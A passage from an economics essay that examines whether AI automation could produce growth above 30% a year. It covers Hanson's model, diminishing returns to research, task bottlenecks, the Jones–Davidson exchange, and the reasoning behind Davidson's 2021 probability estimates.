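Here g_A is general technological progress, n is the growth of the human population and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. The exponents on human labour, other capital and computers are a, b and c. Hanson set them to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02. He assumed general progress of 1% a year, population growth of 1.5% and computer prices that halve every two years, which makes p about 35%. The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling all three inputs less than doubles output.

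Before machines replace workers, the formula gives growth of 2.07% divided by 0.48, or 4.3% a year. Afterwards, labour's exponent transfers to computers, so c rises to 0.27 and a drops to zero. The formula then gives 10.4% divided by 0.23, or 45% a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

The numerator grows fivefold because falling computer prices now make labour cheaper too. The denominator halves because investment can now increase the supply of labour. Multiplying the two effects gives the tenfold rise.

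Most of the increase to Hanson's 45% therefore depends on how fast computers get cheaper. If their price halved every four years instead of every two, growth after the transition would be about 25%. If their price stopped falling, growth would be 4.3%, the same as before the transition. Hanson does not give these two figures, but they follow directly from his formula.

Hanson described his choices as conservative. Raising all three exponents by a fifth, while lowering general progress to keep initial growth about the same, cuts the later doubling time to under six months. Keeping a few jobs for people, with a total exponent of 0.05, lengthens it to 27 months. But he also made two assumptions that are not conservative, that computers never wear out and that producers can build any amount of capital instantly.

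In another version, Hanson let technology improve with production experience, which made the results far more extreme. If labour's exponent falls only from 0.25 to 0.241, the economy's doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, steady growth is no longer possible and the economy keeps accelerating. He preferred the version with a given rate of progress, and recent history supports that choice. Capital's share of income has risen by more than one percentage point in recent decades without growth speeding up like this. Not all of that increase went to computers, but an economy so close to the threshold would probably have crossed it by now.

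## Do diminishing returns to research prevent explosive growth?

Diminishing returns could prevent explosive growth if machines take over research while people still have to make the goods. If φ is −2.1, a tenfold improvement in technology would take about 1,260 times all the research done so far. To keep technology growing by 30% a year, research effort would have to multiply by about 2.3 every year, or about 3,400-fold in a decade.

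Automation might only offset diminishing returns to research. Computers took over much research work in the 20th century, including nearly all the calculation once done by hand, and growth did not speed up. AI could continue this pattern, with researchers using better tools on harder problems while growth stays at its current rate.

If machines can also produce goods and land matters little, growth accelerates even at φ = −2.1, as the general growth condition showed. The objection is therefore strongest when only research is automated.

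### Search limits

Aghion and colleagues studied this case under the name "search limits":

Y = A·L

Ȧ = A^φ · K

A fixed number of people, L, make all the goods, and machines, K, do all the research. People invest a share s of output in research machines, and a fraction δ of the machines wears out each year. While growth is slow, the stock of machines stays near the level at which investment just replaces the worn-out ones, which is K = sAL/δ. Put this into the research equation and divide by A:

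g = (sL/δ) · A^φ

Better technology raises output, which funds proportionally more research machines. If φ is 0, the extra machines exactly make up for the extra difficulty of research, and the growth rate stays constant. If φ is above 0, the growth rate rises as technology improves, and if φ is below 0, it falls. Davidson notes that the result is the same if machines help people make goods, as long as σ is below 1.

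At φ = −2.1, each doubling of technology takes 8.6 times as much research as the one before. Each doubling also doubles the number of research machines, so the next one takes 4.3 times as long. With a constant human staff, it would take 8.6 times as long, so automation slows the decline in growth but doesn't prevent it.

A positive φ doesn't guarantee fast growth either. If φ is 0.5 and 5% of machines wear out each year, growth that starts at 2% takes more than a century to reach 30%.

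The threshold of zero also assumes that research machines never duplicate each other's work. If they do, K has the exponent λ, and growth accelerates only if λ/(1−φ) is above 1, the threshold that Trammell and Korinek also use. This ratio is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%. In this model, 1% better technology leads to 1% more research, so growth accelerates only if that extra research improves technology by more than 1%. The American figure of 0.32 is well below 1, however much researchers duplicate each other's work.

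### How long would a temporary boost last?

Davidson replies that growth would still rise for a while, because research effort would increase sharply as machines took over. That is true, but φ limits how long the boost can last. If research effort jumps overnight and then stays at its new level, a bigger jump makes growth faster at first but also uses up the easier discoveries sooner. With φ = −2.1 and λ = 1, the research equation implies that t years after the jump, technology grows at a rate below 1/(3.1t), however large the jump was, so growth above 30% can last little more than a year.

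If technology was growing by 1.3% a year beforehand, a thousandfold jump in research effort would more than triple the level of technology within about a year. But Davidson counts growth as explosive only if it stays above 30% a year for more than ten years. Research effort would have to jump about 20-fold to reach that rate, then grow a further 3,400-fold over the decade to sustain it. If λ is 0.5, the initial jump has to be about 400-fold, because much of the extra research duplicates other work.

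At 30% a year, output grows about 14-fold in ten years, far short of 3,400-fold, so AI researchers must become much cheaper during a boost of this length.

### Could automated research automate production?

Davidson finds another reply more convincing. Working out how to automate a task is research, so machines that do all the research could go on to automate goods production. The production equation would change from Y = AL to Y = AK, and growth would accelerate even with φ far below zero.

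According to this reply, the search-limits result is correct, but the economy would not stay in that situation for long. The reply works only if machines learn the remaining jobs before research slows too much. At φ = −2.1, each doubling of technology takes 4.3 times as long as the last. If capable robots require technology eight times as good as it was when research became fully automated, which is three doublings, the wait is therefore about 24 times as long as if they required only one doubling.

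These waits probably overstate the difficulty. TFP covers everything from farming to hospital management, whereas a robot is a particular invention, and an economy with a huge research staff could concentrate on it. But the growth equations don't measure how hard robotics is, so this argument is a plausible guess about engineering. Someone who thinks the last jobs will be very hard to automate has no reason to accept it.

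### Easier progress in chips and software

φ also varies widely between fields, which an economy-wide estimate doesn't show. Davidson cites estimates of 0.8 for computer hardware, from Bloom and colleagues, and 0.85 for machine-learning software, from data Besiroglu published in 2020. These fields determine how many AI researchers a given amount of money can buy.

Let B be the number of research machines that one unit of output buys, and hold the rest of technology fixed for now. A higher B means more machines, which raise B further. The equations are the same as in the search-limits case, with B in place of A and a φ of about 0.8. Because this φ is above zero, the number of machines grows faster and faster. The machines can then improve every other technology, even where φ is −2.1, and output can explode although people still make all the goods.

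The table converts the estimates into the ratio that decides the matter. The second column assumes λ = 1.

| Technology | φ | Eventual gain from 1% more research |
|---|---|---|
| Corn yields | −5.4 to −2.8 | 0.16% to 0.26% |
| US economy, baseline | −2.1 | 0.32% |
| US economy, corrected wages | −1.5 | 0.40% |
| World economy over 10,000 years (Jones) | 0.5 | 2% |
| Machine-learning software | 0.85 | 6.7% |
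| Chip density | 0.8 | 5% |

Chips and software easily pass the 1% threshold, but their figures depend on the units. The loop works as described only if a chip with twice the density does twice as much research. If a 1% rise in density raises research capacity by only 0.1%, then 1% more chip research adds 0.5% to research capacity instead of 5%, and the loop fails.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) contains a related criticism. Its model separates efficiency (how much research AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already do) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all). Models without this distinction imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's early work on GPT models. That seems wrong. A more efficient AI system gives the economy more researchers of the same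 quality, but some problems may need better ones.

Davidson's third requirement is that AI researchers are useful outside computing. A billion of them would do little for medicine if each trial still took five years. He claims only that a negative φ for the whole economy doesn't rule out explosive growth after research is automated, and the sector estimates support this. He doesn't claim that the scenario is likely.

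### How well does anyone know φ?

Better measurement seems unlikely to change the answer for the American economy. Correcting the wage series raises the ratio only to about 0.4. The ratio would be 1 if effective research effort had grown as fast as technology, but in their data it grew about three times as fast. Fort and colleagues' patent evidence is a more serious challenge. If something other than harder research has held back TFP, the true ratio is higher, but nobody has shown that it is three times higher.

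The gap between Jones's 0.5 and Bloom and colleagues' −2.1 is harder to explain. Part of it may come from different definitions of research. Models of the very long run often treat everyone as a potential inventor, while Bloom and colleagues count spending on intellectual property, which grew much faster than the population. If tinkerers and shop-floor workers still produce many ideas, total research effort has grown more slowly than that spending, and −2.1 is too low. Research may also have become harder in the 20th century. Davidson says that it could get easier again, since progress may alternate between difficult and easy stretches, and AI might raise φ by helping researchers use what is already known. It could also get even harder. He adds that some papers find a φ above zero, though these estimates are hard to interpret without knowing which λ and which measure of research the papers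 used.

Newer work concentrates on AI software, where a high ratio would matter most. Davidson and Daniel Eth examine this case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They compare the pace of software progress with growth in the number of human researchers. Software progress has probably been faster, which implies a ratio above 1. AI that did all the work of AI development could then keep speeding up its own improvement with a fixed amount of computing power, and might produce dramatically better systems within months.

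However, counting researchers leaves out the computers they use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that progress in algorithms has historically depended on ever more computing power. If larger experiments contributed to past progress, the estimate attributes too much of it to researchers, and adding AI researchers without adding computers would achieve less than it implies. The paper's rough calculation puts the feedback in AI research currently below the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

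Another criticism concerns λ. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, disputes the standard assumption that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Extra researchers help only if they can split the work into useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. With enough researchers, λ should fall, which would lower the ratio even if φ is high.

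This is a good objection to extrapolating the ratio from thousands of researchers to billions, but how much it matters depends on φ. Suppose research effort reaches a ceiling beyond which more researchers add nothing. At φ = −2.1, the next doubling of technology cuts growth by 88%. At φ = 0.85, it cuts growth by only 10%, and even after ten doublings, growth is still about a third of its peak. A ceiling would rule out infinite growth in software, but not a very long burst of growth. Epoch AI still expects that automated research will probably cause a technological explosion.

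Acceleration can also end for reasons that don't show up in past estimates of φ. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), AI progress can amplify itself for a time until rising research difficulty stops this amplification. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives another limit, the time one generation of AI takes to produce the next. Once that time can't get shorter, growth is unlikely to keep accelerating. Both points are stronger objections to literally infinite growth than to a decade of fast growth.

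### Feedback between sectors

Since φ differs so much between fields, a model with one kind of technology can give the wrong answer. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, including Korinek, 2026) instead models a network of research sectors. Research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, which creates a technological loop. Higher output also funds more research, which creates an economic loop. The paper finds that growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. It uses "explosive" to mean that the growth rate keeps rising, not that it passes 30%.

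Cunningham and colleagues, who build on this model, give a way to add up the loops. For each link, they take the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. They multiply these percentages along each path from the level of technology back to new discoveries, then add the products. Technology accelerates if the total exceeds 1, meaning that 1% better technology leads to more than 1% more discoveries a year.

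A simplified example, not from either paper, shows how much the links can matter. Suppose that AI's total research capacity is proportional to the product of software efficiency, chip efficiency and spending on computers, and that this spending rises with technology in the rest of the economy. AI does a fixed share of the research in each field (its Cobb–Douglas exponent), and the number of human researchers is constant. In the long run, growth accelerates if AI's share times λ/(1−φ), summed across the fields, is more than 1.

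| Field | Share automated | λ/(1−φ) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 100% | 0.8 (assumed) | 0.80 |
| Chips | 5% | 5 | 0.25 |
| Rest of the economy | 5% | 0.32 | 0.016 |

Software alone falls short of 1 here, so AI that only improved its own code would eventually slow down. Automating 5% of chip research raises the total to 1.05, which is enough for economic growth to accelerate. Automating 5% of the rest of the economy adds almost nothing. Sharing improvements between organisations can have a similar effect within AI research. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, it can make the whole field self-amplifying even if no single organisation is.

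Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation of their model to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years.

The 5% figure suggests that people could still do most research outside software, but results like this are sensitive to the ratios. In the example above, automating a fifth of chip research would be enough even without any help from software, because 20% of 5 is 1. Yet engineers have relied on computers to design chips for decades, and chip progress has not become explosive. Either 5 greatly overstates what denser chips contribute to research, or a fixed share is the wrong way to describe automation, because the work left to people slows down the rest.

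A singularity in software also would not necessarily cause explosive growth in the world economy. Based on the numbers in the table, if AI does only 5% of the research in the rest of the economy, sustaining 30% TFP growth there would require AI's research capacity to grow about ten-million-fold every year. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction between narrow capabilities, such as making AI code more efficient, and the broad ones that most of the economy needs. Progress in the narrow ones could accelerate while the broad ones improve slowly.

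For growth in output to follow growth in software, automation outside computing would have to go far beyond 5%. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if machines take over more tasks fast enough. The speed of automation is therefore at least as important as φ, and a few tasks that machines can't learn could matter more than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

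## Can tasks that resist automation, or other bottlenecks, keep growth low?

If everything an economy produces depends on a few tasks that only people can do, those tasks limit output however good machines become at the rest. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the gap between economists' modest growth forecasts and the AI industry's dramatic ones to this argument. The argument is a stronger objection to explosive growth than diminishing returns to research, because most fast-growth results assume that machines can take over nearly all the work.

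### A century of automation without faster growth

The simplest model of automation, which Joseph Zeira proposed in 1998, implies that growth should have sped up long ago. It uses the Cobb–Douglas function, with capital's exponent α equal to the share of tasks that machines do. Output per person then grows at the rate of TFP growth divided by 1−α. If TFP grows by 1% a year, raising the automated share from a third to a half raises growth from 1.5% to 2%, and raising the share to three quarters raises growth to 4%. Capital's share of income rises by as much as the automated share. But firms automated a great deal of work in the 20th century, while growth and capital's share both stayed roughly level.

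Aghion and colleagues dealt with this by making tasks gross complements, so that the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1. Suppose machines do a fraction β of the tasks and people do the rest, with each group spread evenly over its tasks. Every automated task then gets K/β units of capital, and every other task gets L/(1−β) workers. At σ = 0.5, total output is A times the harmonic mean of what the tasks produce, an average in which the smallest values count most:

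Y = A / [β²/K + (1−β)²/L]

With unlimited machines the first term in the brackets disappears but the second doesn't, so output can never exceed AL/(1−β)².

Raising β spreads machines over more tasks and concentrates workers on fewer. In the economy as a whole, automation therefore looks like progress that makes workers more productive and machines less productive. That would explain the puzzling fact that past technology seems mainly to have helped workers, even though so many inventions are machines.

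Automation also raises capital's share of income, while the accumulation of machines lowers it. At σ = 0.5, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is (β/(1−β))² · L/K. If machines do half the tasks and there are two units of capital per worker, capital receives a third of income. If machines then take over half of the remaining tasks and nothing else changes, capital's share rises to 82%. But if capital per worker also rises ninefold, the share falls back to a third, because the automated goods become so much cheaper.

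Spending shifts towards sectors with slow productivity growth, so those sectors increasingly determine how fast the whole economy grows. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. In farming, the usual example, machines do most of the work in modern economies, and food is so cheap that agriculture makes up a tiny part of a rich country's output.

As in the survey's example, growth is steady if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and the same reasoning applies to research. At σ = 0.5, automating 2% of the remaining research tasks each year has the same effect as increasing the number of researchers by 4% a year. That is enough to keep technology growing at about its recent rate even if the number of researchers stays constant.

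A century of automation is compatible with steady growth, but the model doesn't explain why growth was steady. Aghion and colleagues get a constant growth rate and a constant capital share only by assuming that machines don't get better at the tasks they already do. If machines do keep improving at those tasks, either growth or capital's share tends to rise. To produce something like recent American history, they had to alternate 30 years of automation with 30 years without any, and they call the resemblance superficial.

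### A permanent bottleneck with a temporary explosion

Now suppose that machines do half of all tasks at no cost and people do the other half, with σ still at 0.5. If the displaced workers do nothing, output doubles. If they move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has twice as many workers, and output quadruples.

Growth then depends on how long the change takes. A quadrupling over five years is about 32% a year, so an economy with a permanent bottleneck can still grow explosively for a while. Over 20 years, the same quadrupling is only 7% a year. In either case, once the workers have moved, growth falls back to the rate at which people get better at the tasks they still do.

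In Erdil and Besiroglu's general formula, output rises by a factor of f^(−1/(1−σ)) if workers move and a fraction f of the tasks stays with people. If workers stay put, the factor is f^(−σ/(1−σ)). The table uses both formulas.

| Tasks made costless | σ | Output if workers stay put | Output if workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
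| 50% | 2/3 | 4 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 90% | 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 90% | 2/3 | 100 times | 1,000 times |

Output has to rise about 14-fold in ten years to meet Davidson's test for explosive growth. At σ = 0.5, if workers can move freely between tasks, machines would have to make about 73% of tasks costless within the decade. At σ = 0.3, the share rises to 84%, which is still well short of all tasks.

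Automating the last tasks raises growth the most. Suppose machines take over 1% of the original tasks every year, again with σ = 0.5 and workers moving to the remaining tasks. Output grows by 2% in the first year and by 4% when half the tasks are left. Growth passes 30% only in the 93rd year, when 8% are left. Erdil and Besiroglu take this pattern as a reason to expect explosive growth even if automation is slow, since removing the final bottlenecks has a large effect. But it can equally be a reason for doubt, because if the final 10% of tasks are never automated, growth in this example peaks at about 21% and then drops back.

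Automating a task also does not necessarily make it costless. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI adds only nine times as much work as people now do on each task, output can rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They estimated that all the computing hardware in existence when they wrote could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers, so software as good as a person would not have made anything abundant without more chips.

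### Ways round the last tasks

One of Davidson's answers to the bottleneck objection is that automation could speed up. At σ = 0.5, growth of 30% a year requires machines to take over about 12% of the remaining tasks every year, six times the rate in the example above. Investment also has to keep up, because if automation outpaces it, machines become the scarce input and the economy grows only as fast as people can build them.

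A second answer is that firms can reorganise work to avoid tasks that are hard to automate. There are many precedents. Shops installed self-service tills without first building robots that could do a cashier's job, and email removed the need to deliver most letters.

Some tasks might stay with people only because customers prefer a person, as the survey acknowledged. Davidson doubted that people would insist on human service often enough to hold the economy back. Erdil and Besiroglu suspect that those who raise this objection haven't seriously considered what it would be like to have AI that can do everything a person does. This preference would probably fade when the machine is both better and much cheaper, at least for tax returns and X-rays.

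The task model's problem with new kinds of work is large. If an economy at σ = 0.5 spreads the same workers over twice as many essential tasks, output falls to a quarter of what it was, the reverse of the quadrupling described earlier. The invention of antibiotics and video calls clearly did not cause output to fall like this.

### Benjamin Jones's review

Benjamin Jones, who wrote the task-model chapter with Aghion and Charles Jones, published a review of Davidson's report titled *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*. He praised the report's balance but called 30% growth very unlikely, without giving a probability.

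His main reason was bottlenecks. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine harvester. But agriculture has fallen from about half of US output to a couple of per cent, so even a harvest that productive has little effect on GDP. Computing power per dollar has grown by more than 30% a year for decades, yet US productivity growth has, if anything, slowed. People still pay high prices for electricity, a trip across town or the repair of a broken leg.

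He also argued that, even if machines could do every task, automation would raise output without limit only if adding machines kept adding something people want. Self-driving cars replace the driver, but a second million of them won't get anyone to work faster and may cause traffic jams. Large gains in transport require inventing a much faster vehicle. The growth equations assume that doubling all inputs doubles output, whatever the output is. That is reasonable when the number of people also doubles, but less obviously right when the same people consume twice as much.

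Davidson answered that living standards can rise a long way without new inventions. Some people already consume more than $1 million a year, while average world output per person was about $10,000. If AI let everyone consume that much, output per person would rise 100-fold, which would take about 18 years at 30% growth a year. Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar point. Rich people spend some of that money on other people's time, for which AI could supply a substitute. But they also spend some on houses in places where few others can have one, and AI can't do much about that scarcity.

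Benjamin Jones objected that this was a different theory of growth. Poor countries mostly fail to use technology that already exists, and economists usually blame corruption, conflict and weak property rights. Davidson replied that a shortage of skills also contributes, since skilled migrants to poor countries often earn nearly as much as they would in rich ones. He added that AI could supply skills directly.

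Jones and Davidson also disagreed about how much bottlenecks would limit income. Jones calculated that income per person would rise by only 50% if AI became infinitely productive at half the tasks in the economy. Davidson, using σ = 2/3, calculated a fourfold increase. Both figures fit a formula that assumes workers stay in their current tasks. Jones didn't state his σ, but 50% corresponds to about 0.37. If displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, income would increase threefold with Jones's implied σ and eightfold with Davidson's. Both calculations are correct given their assumptions, so the dispute is about the value of σ and how easily people change jobs.

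Jones also rejected the historical precedent. Davidson had argued that since growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, another tenfold rise is possible. Jones pointed out that the ratio depends on a very uncertain figure for early growth. If the early rate was zero, the ratio is infinite. The rise of about three percentage points is better established, and nobody has seen growth rise by the 27 points needed to go from 3% to 30%. Davidson imagined an economist in 1600 using the same logic to wrongly dismiss 3% growth. That is a fair warning against ruling out 30%, but a prediction in 1920 of another tenfold rise would still not have come true.

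By the end, Jones and Davidson disagreed less. Growth of 30 per cent a year for a century would make people 250 billion times richer, which Jones considered practically the same as a singularity. He found such growth more plausible over a shorter period, perhaps a decade, and Davidson agreed that the case gets weaker the longer the growth has to last.

### Weak links in American data

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti try to measure how much bottlenecks limit growth. They call the tasks that resist automation "weak links", after the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The March 2026 draft is marked preliminary.

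Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks at 0.3, lower than most estimates of the σ between capital and labour. When machines get cheaper, firms both buy more of them and hand them more tasks, so the σ that economists observe includes some automation and is an upper limit on the σ between tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu relied on estimates of this observed σ when they treated values below about a third as implausible. Jones and Tonetti also note that computers' share of US income rose to 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0% despite the enormous increase in computing power, which is what a σ below 1 would produce.

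In their model, a firm automates a task when a machine and a worker cost the same, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. For American private business since 1950, they estimate that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had still improved at the historical rate, TFP growth since then would have been at least 87% lower.

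These numbers depend on the share of tasks that machines did in each decade, which no official statistics record. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far each had been automated. It estimated that 33% of tasks in private business were automated in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They call this a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half as high as estimated, the 3.6-point advantage of machines would shrink to 0.1 points.

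They then simulated the future, allowing automation in both production and research and setting φ to −2. In one version, machines keep improving at the pace seen across private business. Growth rises slowly to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above the old trend. For about 75 years, the results look almost the same whether machines can eventually do every task or 3% of tasks are never automated.

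In the other version, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than workers do. Growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth at 4.2%. The economy didn't actually grow that fast in 2020, so the dates matter less than the duration. Growth becomes infinite about 40 years after the rapid improvement begins.

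The draft also calculates how much output would rise if AI did some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. With σ = 0.3, the gain is less than 1% for software, which is about 2% of GDP, and less than 20% for all work that people can do at a computer, which the draft puts at a third of GDP. Both figures assume that displaced workers don't move into the remaining jobs. If they could do those jobs equally well, the second gain would be nearly 80%.

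Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of this reasoning but predicts faster growth. The post, written after a talk by Charles Jones, reports 13% growth in 2040 under Jones's fastest scenario, which suggests that his numbers have changed since March. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

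A σ of 0.3 doesn't rule out fast growth, since making 90% of tasks costless would still raise output 27-fold if workers moved to the remaining tasks. Growth is slow in the simulations because machines improve gradually and take over a few tasks at a time, as they did in the past. A system that could learn most remaining jobs within a few years would not fit that pattern, and data on tractors and spreadsheets can't show whether such a system is coming. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only when the vast majority of weak links have been automated. He adds that weak links may bring the dangers sooner while delaying the benefits, because an attacker only has to break one.

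Coey (2025) argues that AI could transform large parts of the economy and greatly raise living standards even if cost disease keeps GDP growth slow. The sectors it transforms would come to make up a smaller share of GDP.

### Land, experiments, laws and delay

Erdil and Besiroglu assess how likely each remaining objection is to block explosive growth. They note that towns and cities cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Together with the energy available from sunlight, this leaves room for output to grow roughly 100-fold with no gain in efficiency. At 30% a year, that would take less than 18 years, so these limits would eventually stop explosive growth but would not keep it from starting.

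It is harder to judge how fast people can build than how much room there is to grow. China sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%, and Erdil and Besiroglu think 30% is not far-fetched if AI helps with the building. They also show that delays in investment don't matter much if the world can expand its capital stock by 30% a year, but a sceptic would mainly dispute whether it can. Mines and power stations, for example, take years to open. As a crude starting point, Erdil and Besiroglu reasoned that one major bottleneck, slower population growth, has appeared while growth rose about 30-fold. That gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth rises another tenfold, though their final estimate of that chance was well below 40%.

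The need for experiments could hold back research in the same way. Benjamin Jones pointed out that any set of facts fits an infinite number of theories, so scientists need new data to choose between them. An AI system that needed a bigger particle collider, he noted, would have to wait a long time for results. The task model shows roughly how much this matters. To push technology growth to 30% even briefly, research effort has to jump about 20-fold. If σ within research is 0.5, the steps that can't go any faster must make up no more than 5% of the work. They surely make up more than that in medicine, with its long trials, but may not in software. An economy with very cheap AI workers could still grow fast for a while without much new science.

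Governments could restrict the training of large AI systems, ban their use in courts and hospitals, or keep them from using copyrighted data. Jones expected pressure for such rules from doctors, lawyers, pilots and public-sector unions, who already resist much slower change. Davidson answered that one permissive region would be enough for explosive growth. If a region with 5% of world output grew by 50% a year and the rest by 3%, world growth would pass 30% after about nine years, provided the region could get the materials it needed.

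Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI is more like nuclear weapons, which governments have controlled only imperfectly, than nuclear power, which governments have held back quite effectively. They also cite England's bans on exporting textile machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers, which smugglers defeated between the 1780s and the 1840s and Parliament abandoned. This example shows that a valuable technology can spread despite restrictions, but it is weaker evidence that the spread will be fast. If AI took six decades to spread, the delay could still keep growth low for much of that time.

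Slow automation could prevent explosive growth even if every task can eventually be automated. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that the gap between AI's first large economic effects and full automation could last that long, because falling computing costs and better software keep making harder tasks affordable to automate. They think the longest plausible gap is 30 to 40 years, and that general-purpose robots are the most likely cause of a long one.

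Unreliable AI would have a similar effect, because people who can't trust the systems may have to check the work or keep the important decisions themselves. In Erdil and Besiroglu's example, people keep a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is a third. Output could then rise at most eightfold, or 23% a year if the rise took ten years.

They rated almost every one of these obstacles "unlikely" to block explosive growth, and harder research "very unlikely". They found slow automation more compelling than most of the others. Their reasons for avoiding high confidence also included regulation and inputs that are hard to expand quickly, such as land, energy and capital. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Their separate ratings can't simply be multiplied together, because several of the obstacles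 work by leaving some tasks to people, and a low σ would make all of those worse at once.

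## How likely did the 2021 report judge explosive growth to be?

Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%, well below the even odds that Erdil and Besiroglu later gave. He was prepared to defend a weaker claim, that the probability is above 10%. He thought a slowdown was more likely than explosive growth, at about 40%.

### Three accounts of the future

Davidson sorted long-range forecasts into three "stories". The standard story extends the steady growth of income per person in the leading economies, about 2% a year since 1900. The label also covers forecasts in which growth fades or rises to 4%. He found the semi-endogenous version, in which growth slows because population growth slows, the most plausible.

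The explosive growth scenario extends the acceleration of gross world product since 10,000 BCE. The models behind it assume that more output still leads to more people, so Davidson trusted them only for a world where AI can replace workers.

The ignorance story relies on neither. If we don't know why growth rose for thousands of years or why it then levelled off, we can't be sure it won't rise again. Davidson argues that ruling out explosive growth takes more knowledge than leaving it open, because a sceptic has to show either that sufficiently capable AI won't arrive this century or that every model predicting an explosion is wrong. This is a good reply to someone who is certain that explosive growth won't happen, but it doesn't yield a probability, since a person who admits to not understanding growth could reasonably say 2% or 20%.

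Davidson gave some weight to the ignorance story but more to Charles Jones's 2001 model. He took the model to imply that growth will now slow unless something restores the ideas feedback loop, so nearly all of his 30% probability of explosive growth depends on AI.

### How 10% and 30% fit together

Davidson put the chance that people develop sufficiently advanced AI in time at more than 30%, and the chance that such AI then causes explosive growth at more than one third. Multiplying these two lower bounds gives the overall figure of more than 10%.

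The 30% figure comes from an appendix, where he multiplied his central estimates for the same two steps, 45% and 60%, to get 27%. He also allowed a 2% chance of explosive growth in a world without such AI, perhaps through brain emulation or radical biotechnology. This added about one percentage point, and he rounded the total of 28% up to 30%. He wrote that he might have said 15% or 60% on a different day, and that only the claim that the probability exceeds 10% was robust.

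The first step, the 45%, is about a "virtual worker", meaning AI that can do anything a top human worker could do remotely. Davidson thought that virtual workers would probably soon develop the robots needed for physical work. He set the deadline at 2080 instead of 2100, because in the growth models it can take a few decades for growth to reach 30% even after machines can do every job. He then averaged three forecasts:

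| Source | Chance of a virtual worker by 2080 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast, based on when enough computing power becomes affordable | 50% | 0.70 |
| Survey of AI researchers, published in 2017 | 45% | 0.15 |
| Davidson's earlier estimate, based on past technologies | 15% | 0.15 |

The weighted average is 44%. Cotra's best guess for 2080 was about 70%, but Davidson was less optimistic about the cheaper ways of training such a system. The survey figure is also a compromise, because the researchers' average answer was about 60% or about 30%, depending on how the survey described full automation.

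Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on growth, so her 80% probability of transformative AI by 2100 already accounts for the possibility that capable AI fails to speed up the economy. Multiplying it by Davidson's 60% would count that possibility twice. Davidson avoided this by treating her work as a forecast of human-level AI, regardless of its effect on growth.

The 60% for the second step is the product of two probabilities. Davidson gave 80% weight to theories in which research drives growth, because they explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth since 1900. With realistic parameters, these theories predict explosive growth once machines can do all the work. He raised the figure to 90% because some other theories predict it too, then cut it back to 80% because all of them might fail in an economy so unlike the present one. He also allowed a 25% chance that a bottleneck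 the models leave out would keep growth below 30%, which gives 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. He added that he would have said 75% if he had estimated the number directly.

The 25% chance of a fatal bottleneck is the weakest part of the estimate, as Davidson admitted he had done very little research on it. If the chance is 75% instead, the second step falls to 20% and the overall probability to about 10%. So a reader who was persuaded by most of the objections about land, laws, experiments and delay, but accepted the rest of the estimate, would reach Davidson's lower bound.

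The same appendix gives probabilities for slower growth. They add up to slightly more than 100% because he rounded them. The last column shows them recalculated from his individual steps.

| Growth of world output per person before 2100 | Davidson | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Above 30% a year for more than ten years | about 30% | 28% |
| Above 5% for more than twenty years, but never explosive | about 8% | 7% |
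| Average between 1.5% and 5% | about 25% | 24% |
| Average below 1.5% | about 40% | 41% |

The probability in the second row looks too low. In this calculation, growth ends up between 5% and 30% only when AI was on course to cause explosive growth and a bottleneck stopped it partway. But gradual automation, or full automation with slow technological progress, could also lead to growth in that range, so some of the probability Davidson gave to the first and third rows probably belongs in the second.

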